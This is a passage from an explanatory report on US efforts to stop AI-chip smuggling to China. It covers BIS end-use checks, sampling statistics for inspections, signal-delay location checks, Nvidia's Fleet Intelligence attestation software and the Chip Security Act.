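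The presumption about 16- and 14-nanometre chips dates from January 2025, although Tom's Hardware presents it as new. The new part is that some designers have lost the simplest way to show that a chip is ordinary. A phone-chip company in Singapore, for example, could previously rely on its packager's transistor count, but now it needs approval or a licence even if the count is far below the limit.

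Israel is the most prominent case. According to Holland & Knight, advanced chip designers based there can't be authorised because Israel isn't on either list of trusted partners, so they face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them. The 33 approved designers that BIS named in January 2025 included Nvidia, Apple and Taiwan's MediaTek, but no company based in Israel. Yet Hindustan Times' *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips* (2026) reports that Nvidia's partners plan to use more than 200,000 of its chips in Israel by 2030. An Israeli start-up could reasonably ask why its country is trusted with Nvidia's best processors but not with its own designs. The risks do differ, since a data centre might pass on finished chips while a designer might misdescribe new ones.

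BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) lets companies in trusted countries count as authorised until 31 December 2026 without applying for approval. To keep that status afterwards, they must have applied, and it lasts only 180 days from the application. A company that applies on 31 December would lose it at the end of June 2027 if BIS hadn't decided by then.

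BIS could reduce the burden on ordinary designers by restoring the packaging routes for small chips from countries such as Israel. A transistor count would still be enough to identify a single large processor. But a company like Huawei would then have a reason to look for an Israeli designer willing to place orders on its behalf, and neither the count nor the designer's share register would show whom the designer was working for.

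## Site inspections and location checks on chips

To help BIS find a chip once a customer has it, officials can visit the site, or a computer elsewhere can send the chip a signal and time the reply. A teardown can identify the factory that made the chip, but not the chip's current location.

### What happens on an end-use check

An *end-use check* is a visit by officials to confirm that exported goods are at the location and with the recipient listed in the paperwork. BIS makes a pre-licence check while it considers an application, to find out whether the buyer is genuine and how likely it is to divert the goods. It makes a post-shipment verification after delivery. Mondaq's *BIS End-Use Checks* notes that BIS can also verify shipments that needed no licence. BIS could therefore have visited Alder, the invented Singapore company, in 2024 even if Alder's server maker had never applied for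 a licence.

Most of the inspectors are export control officers, BIS staff who work from US embassies and consulates. The embassy, or sometimes the host government, first tells the company in writing which transactions the check concerns. The officers then visit the company and review its records, usually without the exporter present. Companies need this notice to find the right papers, but a dishonest one can use it to prepare. US prosecutors allege that smugglers have deceived both government and company inspectors.

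If officers can't complete a check, BIS can put the company on its Unverified List without finding that it did anything wrong. Exporters then can't use licence exceptions for that company and need a statement from it for every shipment. If the host government still hasn't allowed the check 60 days later, BIS starts the process of adding the company to the Entity List.

BIS completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in the 2025 financial year, according to Mondaq's *BIS FY2025 Annual Report Signals Major Increase In Export Enforcement*. Export control officers carried out about 88% of them. The average was about 25 checks per country across all the goods that BIS controls. BIS doesn't spread its checks evenly, so Malaysia may get many more, but the country has approved 117 data-centre projects.

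Only 54 of the 1,840 checks BIS made worldwide in 2025 were pre-licence checks. BIS may have to make more pre-licence checks, because sellers now need licences for most shipments of advanced chips to Malaysia and four other countries. If it received 200 applications for data centres in those countries and wanted to visit each site before deciding, it would need almost four times as many pre-licence checks as it made in 2025.

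BIS has few people for this work. CNAS counted six officers for East, South and Southeast Asia. BIS's 2027 budget request would add 40 officers abroad and nearly 290 enforcement agents, according to Mondaq's *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)*. Mondaq's *Export Controls Are Entering A New Era* reports that Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July 2026 that investigators had more cases and leads than they could handle. He wanted Congress to raise the enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million.

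Sellers also send staff to customers' data centres, as Nvidia did in July 2026 at the White House's urging, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia employee implicated in escalating AI GPU smuggling scandal*. A seller's engineers know what a working server looks like and can bring the company's sales records. But the seller also wants to keep the customer, and its staff see only the places that the customer shows them. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said Nvidia had studied Megaspeed's deployments and "counted every one", according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, but a count of deployed chips leaves out any still in boxes.

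### How many chips to check

Suppose a data centre should hold 10,000 chips and 2% of them are missing. An inspector picks 100 entries at random from the list and looks for each chip. Each one has a 98% chance of being there, so the chance that all 100 are there is

0.98¹⁰⁰ = 0.13.

The inspector therefore has an 87% chance of finding at least one gap. Checking 149 chips raises this to 95%. A sample of 100 works about as well for a site with 100,000 chips as for one with 10,000, so proposals for chip registers can rely on small samples.

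The calculation assumes that chips go missing one at a time. In practice a smuggler would probably take whole servers, with eight chips each. If the inspector opens 13 servers and checks all 104 chips inside, the sample amounts to only 13 independent draws, and the chance of finding a gap is

1 − 0.98¹³ = 0.23.

The inspector would do much better to check one chip in each of 100 servers.

Replicas also weaken the test. If someone has replaced every missing chip with a fake, and the inspector recognises only one fake in ten, each draw has a 0.02 × 0.1, or 0.002, probability of exposing a problem, and the chance of finding anything in 100 draws falls to 18%. Making each chip drawn run a calculation or prove its identity would restore that chance to 87%, but the inspector would still need the repair records to tell a failed chip from a diverted one.

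Sampling servers at declared sites can't cover an undeclared site, however large the sample. Suppose Alder has bought 600 servers and keeps 500 in a hall that BIS knows about and 100 in a hall that it doesn't. An inspector who works from Alder's own list could examine all 500 and find everything in order. But if the list comes from the manufacturers' sales records, one entry in six refers to a server in the undeclared hall. Ten entries drawn at random would have an 84% chance of including at least one of those servers, and Alder would have to explain where it was.

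The source of the list can therefore matter more than the size of the sample. BIS would need serial numbers from every manufacturer that had supplied Alder, and its monthly reports don't include them.

### Timing a signal

A location check by signal delay depends on the speed limit for data. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second. A *landmark server*, whose position is known and trusted, sends a message to the chip and measures how long the reply takes. If it takes 10 milliseconds, the signal has covered at most

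200,000 × 0.01 = 2,000 kilometres

there and back, so the chip is no more than 1,000 kilometres from the server.

Cables rarely run straight, and equipment along the way adds delay, so the chip is usually much closer than the limit. These delays can make a nearby chip look distant but can't make a distant one look near, so a fast reply is much better evidence of a chip's location than a slow one.

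Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a signal through fibre takes at least 26 milliseconds to go there and back. If one of Alder's chips in southern Malaysia answers a landmark server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds, it can't be in Shenzhen. The method works less well near China's border. Shenzhen is less than 900 kilometres from Hanoi, so a chip that answers a server in Hanoi in 10 milliseconds could be in either city. Only a reply in less than about 9 milliseconds would rule out Shenzhen. Radio signals travel through air about 50% faster than light travels through fibre, so a cautious inspector would allow for a larger distance if someone might have built a radio link.

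The landmark server also has to verify which chip is answering. Otherwise Alder could send its chips to Shenzhen and leave a cheap computer in Malaysia to reply for them. Grunewald told Transformer that modern GPUs can prove their identity cryptographically. The chip signs its reply with a secret key, and the landmark server checks the signature. The computer in Malaysia could forward the message to Shenzhen and return the signed reply, but the server would detect the delay from the extra distance. To avoid that delay, Alder would need to extract the key from the chip so that the computer in Malaysia could sign replies.

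A chip that doesn't respond to a location check may be in China, but it may also be broken, waiting in a warehouse or installed in a data centre that has no outside connection for security reasons. A tracking regime would need a rule on how long an owner can leave a chip unresponsive before someone has to visit.

Published evidence that the method works is encouraging but limited. Transformer reports that it was demonstrated successfully on Nvidia's H100 and that companies already use it commercially. Two unnamed sources in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown* say that Alphabet, Google's parent company, tracks its own AI chips across its data centres in a similar way to guard against theft. TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* reports that Nvidia privately demonstrated a version in 2025 that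 timed communication with Nvidia's own servers. The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips* describes the Nvidia version's accuracy as comparable to other internet-based location services.

These accounts include little evidence of how often the method gives a wrong answer or how well it works against an owner trying to defeat it. Alphabet's experience is only partly relevant because Alphabet owns both the chips and the servers that check them, whereas a smuggler would control the chips' end of the connection.

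### Nvidia's software and its approved customers

In 2025 Nvidia said publicly that it couldn't track its products after sale, according to Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling China new bill*. That December the company introduced Fleet Intelligence, which became generally available in May 2026.

The customer installs a small program on each server that reads the chips' temperature, power use, errors and workload levels, and sends this data to an online service that Nvidia runs. On some chips the program also performs *attestation*, a check that the hardware is genuine and that nobody has tampered with its firmware. The chip produces a signed record of its configuration, and an Nvidia server compares this with the expected values. The service repeats the check daily, and a non-working replica couldn't pass it.

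Nvidia's program attests only Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. It can monitor but not attest Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100 and H200, and it doesn't support the older A100 at all. Most of the chips that US prosecutors have named in smuggling cases are A100s, H100s and H200s. The H100 demonstration suggests that Hopper hardware could support attestation, even though Nvidia's program doesn't offer it.

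It is also unclear how the software establishes a chip's location. It groups servers into "compute zones", which can include machines that a customer has enrolled at the same site, but Nvidia's technical description doesn't explain how the service determines that they are there. The version Nvidia demonstrated in 2025 used signal delay. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) notes that Nvidia hasn't explained how it will verify location during audits. If the location comes from a label the customer enters, it is only another declaration, and Alder could enter "Malaysia" from anywhere.

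In November 2026, Bloomberg reported that Nvidia was requiring cloud companies in Southeast Asia to enrol in the software to become official partners, a status that brings preferred access to chips. On 30 November, Nvidia extended the requirement to *neoclouds* (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) everywhere outside the United States. It said that customers could use the software to verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony*. It also promised to keep visiting customers' sites.

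The Korea Times' *Nvidia adds AI chip tracking, security chiefs ahead of Huang's hearings* (2026) reports that the software covers more than 100,000 chips. Bloomberg estimated that Megaspeed alone had imported about 136,000. Nvidia hasn't disclosed any penalty for neoclouds that don't comply, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. A company like Alder, which buys servers through a distributor and doesn't advertise itself as a cloud provider, might never receive the request.

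Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia tightens chip tracking ahead of Huang's congressional appearance* quotes TechCrunch, a technology news outlet, as saying that the software doesn't provide data directly to Nvidia and can't identify smuggled stock by itself. Nvidia could still run the service if it stores the data for its customers and leaves them to show it to BIS. If so, the software mainly helps honest companies prove where their chips are. A smuggler can switch off the program before moving the servers, and BIS will learn of it only if someone notices that the chips have stopped reporting and asks why.

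In July 2026, Nvidia also drew up a list of customers it had investigated and approved, which Tom's Hardware calls a form of "whitelist". A whitelist is stricter than a no-sell list because a new shell company is excluded until Nvidia approves it. Its value depends on how far Nvidia traces each company's owners, and it doesn't stop an approved customer from reselling. Nvidia's own staff could also undermine it, since the defendants in Taiwan's server case include an Nvidia employee.

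### What each check can answer

Most of these checks are good at locating a chip but poor at identifying who controls its owner or who uses its computing power.

| Check | Place | Owner | Controller | User |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIS end-use check | Yes, for the chips that officers examine, on that day | Partly, from invoices and company papers | Only if records or interviews reveal it | Partly, if officers ask for customer contracts and usage records |
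| Seller's visit | Yes, with the same limits | Partly, by comparison with sales records | Rarely | Rarely |
| Signal delay | Within a certain distance, while the chip answers | No | No | No |
| Fleet Intelligence | Yes, if Nvidia measures the location itself | No, only who enrolled the chip | No | No, only how busy the chip is |
| Nvidia's whitelist | No | Yes, for the approved buyer at the time of sale | Depends on Nvidia's research | No |

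Location checks wouldn't reveal Cedar's engineers if they used servers that stayed in Malaysia, but the checks could confirm which data centre's customer files BIS needs to read.

A BIS officer is the only inspector in the table who can normally ask about all four, as BIS agents could when they interviewed Megaspeed's chief executive. Officers cannot visit every site, so it would be sensible to use signals to confirm the location of most chips and send officers where the signals stop or the ownership looks doubtful.

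### Where the Chip Security Act stands

The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the Chip Security Act on 26 March 2026, as its *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026) confirms. The committee backed the bill by 42 votes to 0, and neither the House nor the Senate had yet passed it, according to the bill record in The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. In the summary of *AI Chip Smuggling*, Kozlowskyj (2026) wrongly says that Congress approved the bill that day. Her later statement that Congress approved it "for a full House vote" is closer.

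Supporters then tried to attach the Chip Security Act to the annual defence bill. By November it was in the Senate's version, and the Trump administration had discussed it with lawmakers without endorsing it, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026) reports that the defence bill passed by the House contained no comparable chip provisions. Negotiators therefore had to decide whether to keep the Senate's. On 3 December Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, became the last lawmaker to give the required consent, according to Eastland, who relied on unnamed sources. The Act was likely to become law, because Congress has passed a defence bill every year for decades, but both chambers still had to pass the final package and the president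 had to sign it.

The full Senate did pass a separate bill, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, in May 2026. That bill would pay people who report illegal exports, according to the Office of Senator Warner's *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (2026).

Legis1 says the Chip Security Act would give the Commerce Department 180 days to introduce the requirements, but the committee's text gives it a year. The shorter period probably comes from the original wording, which the committee replaced in March.

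Infobae, summarising MIT Technology Review, reports that signals from the chip would be harder to evade than the inspections or sworn statements the bill would also accept. It adds that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group in Washington, found signals to be the cheapest option. If the Commerce Department accepted a sworn statement alone, Alder could meet the requirement with the same kind of false promise it gave its server maker.

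### Objections to tracking

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and physicist who co-sponsored the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could comply. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia hasn't confirmed his account. Nvidia's decision to make its own software compulsory for neoclouds is better evidence that some form of tracking is feasible. The association's objection is still partly valid for older chips, and for proof that would hold up against a determined smuggler.

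Nvidia has also questioned the need for tracking. It told MIT Technology Review in October 2026 that the diversion found by authorities and the media was "a drop in the ocean" compared with the computing power China already has. That comparison leaves out undetected diversion. Location checks on a large random sample of exported chips would be one way to measure it.

Recording chip locations raises the same privacy concern as a chip register, but TRT World reports that security specialists think location checks can protect customers' confidentiality. A signal-delay check needs only a chip's identity and its reply time, and knowing which country the chip is in is enough for most export rules. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence program collects much more, including how heavily customers use their chips, so a data centre could reasonably accept a location check but object to the rest. Nvidia has published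 the program's source code, so customers can see what it sends.

The security objection is that a tool for finding chips could also be used to control them. *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025) reports that China's cyber regulator summoned Nvidia in the summer of 2025 over claims that its chips had location tracking and could be shut down remotely. Nvidia denies that its chips contain backdoors and says its Fleet Intelligence software only observes. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* notes that Nvidia couldn't use the software to switch off a smuggled chip. The Chip Security Act wouldn't require a shutdown feature.

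Foreign buyers still have some reason to worry, because Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require advanced processors to verify their licences before they could connect. This would be much more useful against smuggling than a location report, which leaves a stolen chip working. It would also give the US government, or anyone who broke into the licensing system, a way to disable another country's data centres.

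Opponents also expect American companies to lose sales because of tracking. A former congressman argues in Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026) that Congress made this mistake in 1998, when it put commercial satellites under the export rules for weapons. Foreign manufacturers responded by advertising satellites without American parts. He warns that AI customers could likewise turn to Chinese chips, and notes that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI processors in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier.

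The satellite case is a fair warning about strict licensing, but the Huawei figures are weak evidence of how buyers would respond to tracking. The figures cover sales inside China, where US controls already kept out Nvidia's best chips and Chinese companies had few alternatives. They don't show that a buyer in Malaysia or Brazil would give up Nvidia's chips to avoid a location check.

In a June 2026 letter, some companies in the industry rejected the claim that the bill would hurt American sales abroad, according to *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*. Supporters argue that tracking would make it safer to sell advanced chips to countries such as Malaysia and Indonesia. That argument has become stronger since November 2026, when both countries came under a licence requirement. If a data centre there could prove that its chips had not been moved, BIS would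 have a reason to approve its next order, although it would still want to know who was using the chips.
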